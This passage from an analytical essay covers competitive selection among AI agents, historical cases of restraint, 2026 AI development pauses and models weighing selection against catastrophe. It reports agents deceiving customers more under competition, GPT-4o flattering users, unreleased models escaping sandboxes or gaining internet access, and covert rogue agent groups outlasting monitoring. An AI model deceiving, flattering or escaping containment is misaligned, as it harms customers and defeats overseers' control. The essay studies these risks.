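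The experiment varied the number of assistants in each game. Welfare in the table is the total payoff, scaled from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). Both measures are averages over the last 100 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
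| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

These effects are large, and they last as long as the rule does. Random switching kept producing new Collective users, but they stayed rare in the large groups.

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in how groups form. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them and prosper, and others will copy its members. A group of 64 will almost never be all Collective. But group size also changes how much a player loses by contributing. In the public good game, contributions double and everyone shares the result, so a player who puts in one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Part of the apparent effect of group size is therefore an effect of payoffs, and a designer who couldn't make groups smaller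 might get some of the benefit by returning more to contributors.

The population mix mattered too. Users copied strategies that outperformed those around them, and in large groups playing the public good game, 65 per cent ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies. These did more harm than any other model's when everyone used them, and groups made up mostly of them earned close to the lowest possible welfare. Gemini's Selfish strategies ended with only 16 per cent of users, although they kept welfare fairly high even in groups with no Collective strategies.

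Selection here was much weaker than in the arithmetic market. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73 per cent of the time. The results changed when Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection, but large groups remained riskier.

Two studies in which agents influence each other but do not undergo selection also found effects of group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that outcomes change non-linearly with group size, in ways that differ between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and concluded that larger groups are probably at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on a bad collective opinion.

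*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) initially appears to show the opposite. It also uses a game in which players must contribute enough to avert a disaster, but varies how many agents compete to be copied. When only the players at one table competed, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With the risk set at 0.9, tables selected this way met their target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the models were picked at random. When at least seven or eight agents competed, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high levels of risk.

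The two findings are compatible because the number of agents who play a game together differs from the number who compete to be copied. An agent that contributes little always out-earns its own partners, so it wins if they are its only rivals. In a wider comparison, it may lose to agents from groups that met their target. This suggests that customers who compare an AI agent with the whole market will reward freeloading less than customers who compare it only with the agents it deals with directly. But the result is fragile, since the winner changed when selection was weak and when one of the candidate models was missing.

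### Conventions and committed minorities

Behaviour can also spread through a population in which no agent is replaced. In the experiments in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each named a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

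With ten letters to choose from, populations of three of the four models agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Tests of single agents did not reliably predict which letter a population would settle on. Llama-3.1-70B agents with no history chose M over Q 51 per cent of the time, too close to even to count as a bias, yet all 40 populations settled on M.

The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. In the table, the stronger letter is the one that populations tended to adopt when left alone.

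| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The lowest figure above zero, 2 per cent, represents a single agent and comes from three runs with a shorter memory than the others. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B is zero because its populations dropped the weaker letter without any outside push.

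This kind of change could outlast the people who caused it. With three of the four models, a population whose agents remembered only one letter kept using it for as long as the researchers watched, whichever letter it was. The committed agents could probably have left once everyone had switched, but Flint Ashery and colleagues didn't test this. In the markets and games above, the rule had to stay in force for the change to last.

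But agents lose nothing by saying Q instead of M, so experiments with letters can't show whether a convention would survive if keeping it cost money, as honesty did in the imaginary retail market.

Later work casts doubt on any general tipping point. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) combined simulations of agents with a mathematical model of very large populations. As populations grew, the share of committed agents needed for each change settled at a constant value, so results from moderately large groups may carry over to larger ones. But the share depended heavily on the direction of change. For one pair of conventions, 3 per cent was enough to move the population one way, while moving it back took more than 63 per cent. Anyone hoping to establish a good convention among AI agents would have to measure the threshold for that particular change, and someone hoping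 to establish a harmful one could do so too.

### Pressure without copying

Competition can change agents even if nobody copies the winners. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested six models in 50 scenarios where agents bid against each other and revised their own strategies. Over time, the agents deceived customers more, even where honest bidding could still have worked, and made more excuses for doing so.

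Agents that only talk to one another seem to change less. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents with assigned cultural values held long discussions, and their values shifted comparatively little. The bigger problem was that many agents failed to express their assigned values from the start. Another language model scored the agents and agreed only moderately with human judges, so the measurements are approximate.

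These two set-ups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but their results fit the view that rewards cause more drift than conversation does. They also cast some doubt on how much developers can achieve by setting agents' initial dispositions, since an agent may not act on the values written into its prompt.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of the runs are very short. In the replicator example, the friendly share falls only from 99 per cent to 98.9 per cent after ten generations. An experiment with 12 or 20 agents could not detect that change, because each agent makes up at least 5 per cent of the population and chance would outweigh an advantage of 1 per cent. Small experiments can therefore find only strong selection, whereas the long-run worry is largely about weak selection that nobody stops. Willis and colleagues come closer by running 2,000 generations, but their agents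 are fixed programs that can't learn anything new.

The experimenters also chose the payoffs. They could set the fine for a mistake at 500 units, and no firm could avoid it by moving to another country. Unsurprisingly, someone who sets all the payoffs can steer the population, and no simulation of this kind tests whether governments or firms would agree on such a rule.

The experiments involve few models, and several used only one model per population, while real markets mix many. Varying the prompt may also miss the level at which most selection happens. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the evolving units are whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, release and abandon. Retraining can change a model far more deeply than rewording its instructions can.

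Finally, the agents don't control their own reproduction. In most of these experiments, a script decides which agents get copied. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) can instead spend energy to create offspring that inherit slightly altered personality traits. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents reproduced without prompting, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps while food was plentiful. In both cases, though, the simulation produced the offspring, and the researchers had set what reproduction required.

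In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models could carry out more of their own reproduction. Very small models could reproduce and evolve, and selection improved them. But he judges that a large model can't yet replicate by teaching its offspring, for both technical and economic reasons. A large model that copied its own file would produce exact copies, which wouldn't evolve. For now, developers and customers decide which capable systems multiply. A script that copies profitable agents is therefore less artificial than it looks, and people still control the selection it represents.

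### The case for simple designs

The experimenters know about most of these gaps but defend their methods. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their work to laboratory studies of evolving microbes. They argue that they might learn less from a more realistic market, because it would be harder to tell which feature caused the change. A single clear case is enough for their aim, which was to show one set of conditions sufficient for AI agents to evolve an undesirable trait.

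Willis and colleagues describe their results as a map of where selection tends to lead, not as a forecast of how quickly any real population would get there. A designer could use it to see when a system of agents needs extra protection, such as reputations or limits on what agents may do. Vallinder and Hughes similarly propose their giving game as a test for the gradual loss of cooperation. Such tests are cheap, at $10.21 per run with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini, or about $86 for all 15 runs of the basic game.

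This defence is convincing for the direction of an effect but much less so for its size. If charging for tokens sharply reduces accuracy in a toy market, a regulator has good reason to check for the same side effect in a real one, but not to expect a fall of 27 points. The experiments also support the theoretical claim that rules matter a great deal, and they show that the same rule can help one model and harm another.

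Several missing experiments would be easy to run. Researchers could reverse a payment rule halfway through and see whether the lost trait returns, remove a committed minority after it has won over the majority, or give honest agents a 1 per cent disadvantage in a population large enough to detect the effect. The last experiment needs thousands of agents and many generations, and funding for test environments of this kind is on offer through the multi-agent safety call.

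## The record of competition and restraint so far

Past events give some evidence about whether real competitors would agree to change the rules, which simulations can't show. In a few well-documented cases, actors under competitive pressure refrained from something that competition rewarded, reversed it, or failed to do either.

### How farming spread

The rise of agriculture is Assadi's main example of a change that competition drove and almost nobody chose. Farming produces more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

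Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, so it is hard to believe that farming spread because it gave people better lives. A 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, which Assadi cites, found signs in European genes that the farmers themselves had spread across the continent, which need not have happened if foragers had simply copied neighbours they envied. On Hear This Idea, Assadi added that some people think newer work on ancient DNA supports the same account. It also fits the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers may have kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea.

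We can learn more from this evidence about how farming spread than about what people wanted. Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive in which people say they would rather have stayed foragers. Some may have valued stored grain or a permanent home enough to accept worse health, and whoever first planted crops presumably chose to. But nobody could have chosen a world of farmers. Assadi objects to the writer Jared Diamond's description of farming as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", on the grounds that no one chose it.

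Farmers could have displaced foragers with only a small advantage in growth. If they began as 1 per cent of a population and grew 0.1 per cent a year faster than foragers, they would make up half of it after about 4,600 years, but in the first 50 years their share would rise only from 1 to 1.05 per cent. A band that foresaw the outcome would have had to persuade every other band to stop farming, including bands it had never met. Going back would have been even harder, since foraging couldn't have fed the larger population.

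### How governments phased out CFCs

Competitors have sometimes restrained themselves on a global scale. Assadi's example is the campaign against CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and later they agreed to end it. Any country that kept using these cheap, familiar chemicals could have undercut the rest, but every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production almost stopped.

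The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had advantages that Stone Age foragers lacked. Fairly few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to restrain. Members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid into a fund that helped poorer countries switch. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell within a few years.

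Most importantly, manufacturers developed substitutes. In the replicator model's terms, substitutes left little disadvantage in giving up CFCs, and the trade rules may have turned giving them up into an advantage. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that rivals can give up something competition rewards when doing so puts them at little disadvantage and cheating is visible, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so when the disadvantage is large.

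Assadi also describes a smaller arrangement that needed no government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot each day. Every fisher had a reason to notice a neighbour in the wrong place, so enforcement took almost no effort.

### Users who liked flattery

Of these cases, the closest to selection among AI systems is the effect of users' preferences on chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Users in small-scale tests had liked the new version. OpenAI released it even though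 some of its own testers had thought it seemed slightly off.

OpenAI could overrule its users so quickly because it controlled every running copy of the model. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have withdrawn them. OpenAI also had little to lose by removing the flattery, because people were mocking it in public and keeping it might have hurt the company more.

In a second episode, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but reversed the removal under pressure from users. Many protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some users just wanted a tool they were used to, so the protest wasn't simply a demand for flattery. Still, some users were defending a trait they liked, and that kind of attachment makes a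 trait harder to remove the longer it has been around.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own figures only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. By then the company had made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints, so some of what users had liked about GPT-4o carried over to its successor, which tracking only the available models would not have revealed.

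Neither episode closely resembles the imaginary retail market, where the honest agents lose a little money every year, nobody protests, and no journalist writes about it. A developer that can reverse an embarrassing update in a few days may still be unable to resist a small, steady commercial pressure that it hardly notices.

### Pledges and pauses by AI developers

Developers also compete on speed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

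Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, citing competition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work later that year:

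| When, in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training in its higher-risk practice environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

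The summer and September pauses followed security failures. OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it), according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause. OpenAI paused again in September after another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October.

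These pauses probably gave OpenAI a lasting improvement in security. They didn't delay it much, since 11 days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. A company with agents escaping from its systems also has commercial reasons to pause and repair those systems.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, because no incident forced it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the company had moved pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and one such delay every year would use up the lead in a little over two years unless rivals also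 slowed down.

The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it appears. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic kept releasing products, and that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that the company delayed something, because its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors.

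Amodei also thinks competition can reward restraint. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would reduce or even remove the disadvantage of behaving well. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, giving other employers a false impression of what matters to recruits. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits or customers know and care about.

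Anthropic kept control over when to restrain itself in both the February decision and the November delay, though the two seem to contradict each other. In February it gave up a commitment that might have bound it at a bad moment, and in November it slowed down at a time and for a period that it chose. Addressing selection requires restraint that holds at bad moments too, because a rule that lapses whenever a rival gets close leaves the rival's advantage in place. One voluntary delay is evidence that a company will give something up for safety, but not that it would keep doing so.

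### The voluntary accord

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) named competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on a single page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of each board review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump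 Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

Those controls don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so they can't show whether rivals would keep to an agreement that limited it. They might make such an agreement easier to check later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know whether they will comply.

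Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September declarations. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because start-ups can't absorb the fixed costs that large developers can. UA.News reports that a private agreement to slow down might count as cartel collusion, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

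AI development has one of the conditions that helped limit CFCs, a small number of leading producers, but lacks most of the others. A company that forgoes a more capable model has no equally profitable substitute to sell, a country outside an agreement faces no trade penalty, and nobody can detect a hidden training run by sampling the air. One reason for optimism is that the companies changed their stated positions within weeks when the danger became visible. The earlier calculation used an invented 2 per cent chance that governments would widely adopt a workable rule, and that low chance almost cancelled the advantage of a small field. Events since September give some reason to think this chance can rise quickly after a shock, but little reason to put it much higher today.

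### What the incidents drew attention to

Incidents in 2026 involving many interacting AI agents made multi-agent safety a present concern. The added attention may not make long-run selection less neglected.

So far, the response has mostly concerned the near term. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) recommends standard identities and registries for agents, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) draws four lessons, mainly about how groups of agents can collude, fail all at once, or misbehave even when their members seem safe.

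Anderson discusses selection briefly. He argues that anything that breaks up rogue groups of agents, including deliberate monitoring, will tend to leave the most covert and persistent ones. Records of such groups may also enter the training data of later models and reinforce the behaviour from one generation to the next, although he doesn't expect a large effect. The idea predates the summer's incidents, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) had already listed selection pressures among seven risk factors. The Cooperative AI Foundation also announced the multi-agent funding call before the incidents, on 11 June.

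If the attention doubles the 40 FTEs in multi-agent safety and gradual disempowerment, but none of the newcomers studies long-run selection, the lead over AI safety as a whole falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points on the middle count. The narrow count stays at about five people, so by that measure the problem is as neglected as before. This seems the most likely result for now, because people respond to incidents, and slow selection may not produce one. The new work could still make selection easier to study. For example, a registry of agents would let researchers measure which kinds are spreading and how fast.

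### From a few years to several centuries

Many practices in recent history look like competitive handicaps. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi also mentions constitutions and religions that have kept particular features for a very long time. Someone judging by the last two centuries might conclude that competition leaves plenty of room for choice.

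Assadi argues that this period may be misleading. Economic growth has outpaced population growth, so most people live far above subsistence and can afford choices that put them at a disadvantage. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he discussed the economist Robin Hanson's term for such a period, the "dreamtime". It could end if technology approached its physical limits while the population kept growing, and digital minds could multiply very fast. Assadi considers this open to debate, partly because some researchers dispute that human population growth must eventually speed up again.

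His other reason is that technology has changed too quickly for selection to eliminate less competitive institutions. An institution suited to one level of technology has little time to displace its rivals before technology changes again and different traits become advantageous. If progress slowed, the most competitive institutions would have time to spread everywhere. The survival of a disadvantageous practice during a century of rapid change is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a long period of stability.

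Even without these complications, a short record can't distinguish a durable rule from a fragile one. Suppose a fragile treaty has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year and a durable one has a 0.1 per cent chance. The fragile treaty has a 67 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, roughly the age of the Montreal Protocol, and the durable one has a 96 per cent chance. Seeing a treaty last 40 years therefore raises the odds that it is durable by a factor of only about 1.4. Over 500 years, the fragile treaty has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving and the durable one has a 61 per cent chance.

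The AI cases provide even less information. They cover less than two years and only a few companies, most in one country and responding to the same events, so they are far from independent tests. But if owners replace their AI systems often, better evidence might not take centuries to arrive.

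## Models that weigh selection work against preventing catastrophe

Neither the experiments nor the historical record shows how much of the future's value would be lost to selection. Any comparison between work on selection and work on preventing catastrophes therefore relies on some guesses, and a model shows how much each guess affects the result.

### Surviving and flourishing

In his *Better Futures* essays (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, who works with the research organisation Forethought, divided the expected value of the long-run future into two factors. He wrote the technical supplement with Philip Trammell.

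Surviving, or $S$, is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock in a future of almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals. Flourishing, or $F$, is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids all such events. MacAskill measures it as a percentage of the best feasible future, which he puts at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value of the future is then roughly

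$$V\approx S\times F$$

His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for $S$ and 10 per cent for $F$. On a scale where the best feasible future scores 100 points, the expected value is 8. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as it could feasibly be would raise it to 80, a gain of 72. Poor quality therefore costs 36 times as much as failing to survive. In general,

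$$\frac{\text{loss from poor quality}}{\text{loss from not surviving}}=\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

On the same figures, raising $F$ from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

Each of these gains assumes that the other problem stays as it is. Together they add up to 74 points, but the future falls 92 points short of the maximum. The other 18 points come only from solving both problems, because removing the risk of catastrophe would be worth 20 points instead of 2 in a world that was sure to flourish if it survived. Improving the future would therefore make survival more important.

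Selection can affect either factor. If competition irreversibly destroyed nearly everything of value by 2100, that would count as a failure to survive. Work on long-run selection is mostly about a slower process, which lowers $F$.

### How far the ratio can move

The figure of 36 depends heavily on the assumption that survivors achieve only a tenth of what they could. The next table keeps the chance of survival at 80 per cent and varies the rest. Its last column is based on a pure guess that selection causes a tenth of the loss from poor quality.

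| Value achieved by survivors | Points lost to catastrophe | Points lost to poor quality | Ratio | Points lost to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 56 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 12 | 32 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 1 | 1.6 |

Catastrophe does more damage in better worlds because there is more to lose. If survivors achieve about 29 per cent or more of what is feasible, selection is a smaller problem than catastrophe, although poor quality as a whole is still a much larger problem than catastrophe.

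MacAskill and Trammell consider a wide range of ratios. If the chance of survival is 65 per cent and survival would bring 50 per cent of achievable value, the ratio is 1.9. If those figures are 99 per cent and 1 per cent, it is 9,801. They settle on about 100.

Much of this disagreement is about ethics. Someone who thinks a free, rich society without disease or poverty would be nearly as good as possible will put $F$ high. MacAskill thinks such a society could still fall far short of the best feasible future, for example by mistreating digital minds or wasting most of the resources in space. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that later generations probably won't converge on it.

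Most of those failures could happen without competition. For example, a peaceful world government with mistaken views about digital minds could mistreat them for a billion years. Crediting selection with all 72 points would therefore be wrong.

Attributing even a tenth of the loss to selection can be a strong claim, depending on $F$. If $F$ starts at 10 per cent, removing selection would have to raise it to 19 per cent to recover 7.2 points, which means that selection was destroying nearly half of what survivors would otherwise have achieved. If $F$ starts at 60 per cent, a tenth of the loss is only 4 percentage points of $F$, so selection destroys about a sixteenth of what they would have achieved.

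MacAskill notes that the expected ratio might exceed an analyst's median estimate if the analyst takes the extreme ratios seriously. The expected ratio can mislead, because the extreme ratios occur where the future is worth so little that catastrophe hardly matters. An analyst should instead average each loss and then divide. If $F$ is equally likely to be 10 or 60 per cent, for example, the average of the two ratios is 19, but the expected losses are 52 points from poor quality and 7 from catastrophe, a ratio of 7.4.

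MacAskill and Trammell also ask which worlds people save when they prevent a catastrophe. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with $F$ at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with $F$ at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average risk is 20 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they did so in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one. The risk of catastrophe lowers the expected value of the future by just 0.38 points, while poor quality lowers it by about 70, a ratio of 185.

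This matters for selection because intense competition could make a world badly run in both respects, by tempting developers to cut corners on safety now and stopping them from restraining competition later. The correlation might also run the other way. If powerful AI turns out to need little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but the same amount of computing power will later produce more value, so the worlds that people save would be better. MacAskill and Trammell think this consideration is weaker, but call the matter debatable.

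Extinction might also be less bad than it seems if somebody else would use the resources. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would build a civilisation if only humans died out, and give roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. This lowers the value of preventing a pandemic that kills only people more than it lowers the value of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI could spread through space and take the resources that others would have used.

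### From scale to priorities

MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say these differences roughly cancel. A scale advantage of 100 would then make flourishing work about 100 times as valuable at the margin, but they conclude only that it is at least roughly as valuable as survival work. MacAskill says tractability stops him from being confident that flourishing work ranks higher. He evidently doesn't take the product of his estimates at face value, and he is right not to, because the estimates are so rough.

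Their argument about neglectedness concerns future as well as present staffing. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of them. Society will spend far less than that, but because people don't want to die, they will demand more protection as the dangers become obvious. There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well.

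The same fact makes flourishing work harder, because advocates have to persuade people to care about something they don't care about now. Work on selection is partly an exception. Customers of the dishonest sales agents in the imaginary retail market lose money today, so a campaign against such agents could draw on ordinary self-interest. The agents' owners would oppose it out of self-interest too. MacAskill hopes that in some areas, such as the ownership of resources outside the solar system, advocates can get sensible rules adopted while nobody is paying attention. That is less likely to work for rules that reduce existing firms' profits.

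He and Trammell are most encouraged by the history of AI safety. A decade or so ago, they were sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Researchers then clarified the problem and founded organisations, and the field became tractable. This is a fair reason to expect that a field that looks hopeless may not be, but it is one example, chosen because it went well. It also mainly shows that a field can become able to absorb people and money. It is harder to establish how much AI safety research has reduced the risk of takeover.

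### Whether survival must come first

MacAskill's model multiplies two factors, so the product is zero if either one is, and the priority depends on which factor a person can improve more. Many people conclude that preventing catastrophe has to come first because an extinct civilisation has no values to protect, but in the model this makes survival necessary without giving it priority over the other factor, which is also necessary.

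A better version of the argument is about timing. If an AI takeover could happen within ten years and selection would take a century, everyone could work on takeover now and turn to selection afterwards. To see what this would gain, suppose that 50 people who would have studied selection instead join 1,000 people working on catastrophes, and that doubling the catastrophe field would solve 10 per cent of the problem. The 50 would solve

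$$10\%\times\log_2\frac{1{,}050}{1{,}000}=0.70\%$$

of it. On MacAskill's figures, that is 0.7 per cent of 2 points, or 0.014 points. The move is a mistake if ten years without work on selection would put more than 0.2 per cent of its 7.2 points permanently out of reach. If survivors would achieve 60 per cent of what is feasible, the move gains 0.084 points, and the delay would have to cost at least 2.6 per cent of the 3.2 points at stake.

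Whether ten years of waiting would do that much damage depends mostly on how soon lock-in comes and how long the effects of early work last. Fields also take time to build, and MacAskill accepts that new areas of work on flourishing may not produce results before superintelligence arrives. He says they look comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away. If it is closer than that, the case for joining an established safety team is probably stronger for someone with relevant skills.

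MacAskill also agrees that obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. His model counts only long-run value, so his ratio omits a reason to prevent catastrophe that matters to anyone who gives those obligations much weight.

### Leaving the problem to better-informed successors

One objection 80,000 Hours lists to working on gradual disempowerment is that the problem may be solved without this work, because if humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI systems will help it deal with this one. The objection applies at least as well to selection, which may take longer to cause harm.

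MacAskill takes seriously the case for discounting early work on problems that arise late in the development of AI. Such problems will get more AI labour, early work on them is more likely to prove irrelevant, and its effects are harder to predict. He thinks this often justifies greatly reducing the work's estimated value, but that the value can still be very high after a 90 per cent cut. Some problems arrive early, some opportunities close early, and early work can influence when and how people use superintelligent help.

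Another reason to doubt that later actors will deal with selection is that much of the difficulty lies in getting competitors to accept a rule. A better-informed government may know exactly what to do and still refuse to go first. The AI systems that advise it will also be products of the competition, and a system that became popular by making money for its owners may not give the best advice on limiting how they make it.

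Yet this reply also partly undermines the case for early work. If later actors fail only in worlds where governments can't cooperate, a paper written today will probably achieve little in those worlds either, and a discount of 90 per cent would be too small. Early work is more valuable if it makes later actors more likely to succeed. With 7.2 points at stake, raising their chance of success from 90 to 92 per cent would save 0.144 points, a fifth of the loss that would otherwise remain. Building inspection methods or a habit of reporting how AI populations change might do this, but a detailed plan for regulating the AI systems of 2080 almost certainly wouldn't.

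### Aligned AI that competes on equal terms

If AI systems with good values can compete as well as any others, selection does little to favour other values. In the best-known statement of this idea, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) proposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources or power that the holder can later use for almost any purpose. If the assumption holds, and people with aligned AI start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 90 per cent of the influence over the future.

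In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out several ways this could go wrong. An AI system that defers to its user also defers to the user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival does not. People may be unable to copy a strategy that they can't understand. Unaligned systems may also care more about the distant future than people do. paulfchristiano regarded this last difference as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still cause much of the universe's potential value to be lost.

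Both can be right. Suppose that people hold 90 per cent of the resources but spend half of them on the near term, while unaligned AI systems hold the rest and invest all of it. The people's share of long-run influence falls from 90 to 82 per cent and then stays there. Losing eight points is serious, but with a steady disadvantage of 1 per cent per generation, they would eventually lose nearly all their influence.

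paulfchristiano answered the objection about deference by saying that users needn't understand every step. A user could tell an AI system to acquire flexible influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it. Wei Dai replied that his earlier writings had described a much narrower kind of obedience, which was safer but less competitive. The exchange didn't fully settle what such a system would do. The post's author also shared one of the worries, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

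Carl Shulman has calculated how small a handicap the patient altruists described earlier could face if they spread through space by sending machines that copy themselves at each star. The instructions to create happy lives at the end would take up a tiny part of each machine's memory. Even if those instructions slowed a machine by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind a purely greedy rival after traveling 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so the gap could never grow large enough to matter.

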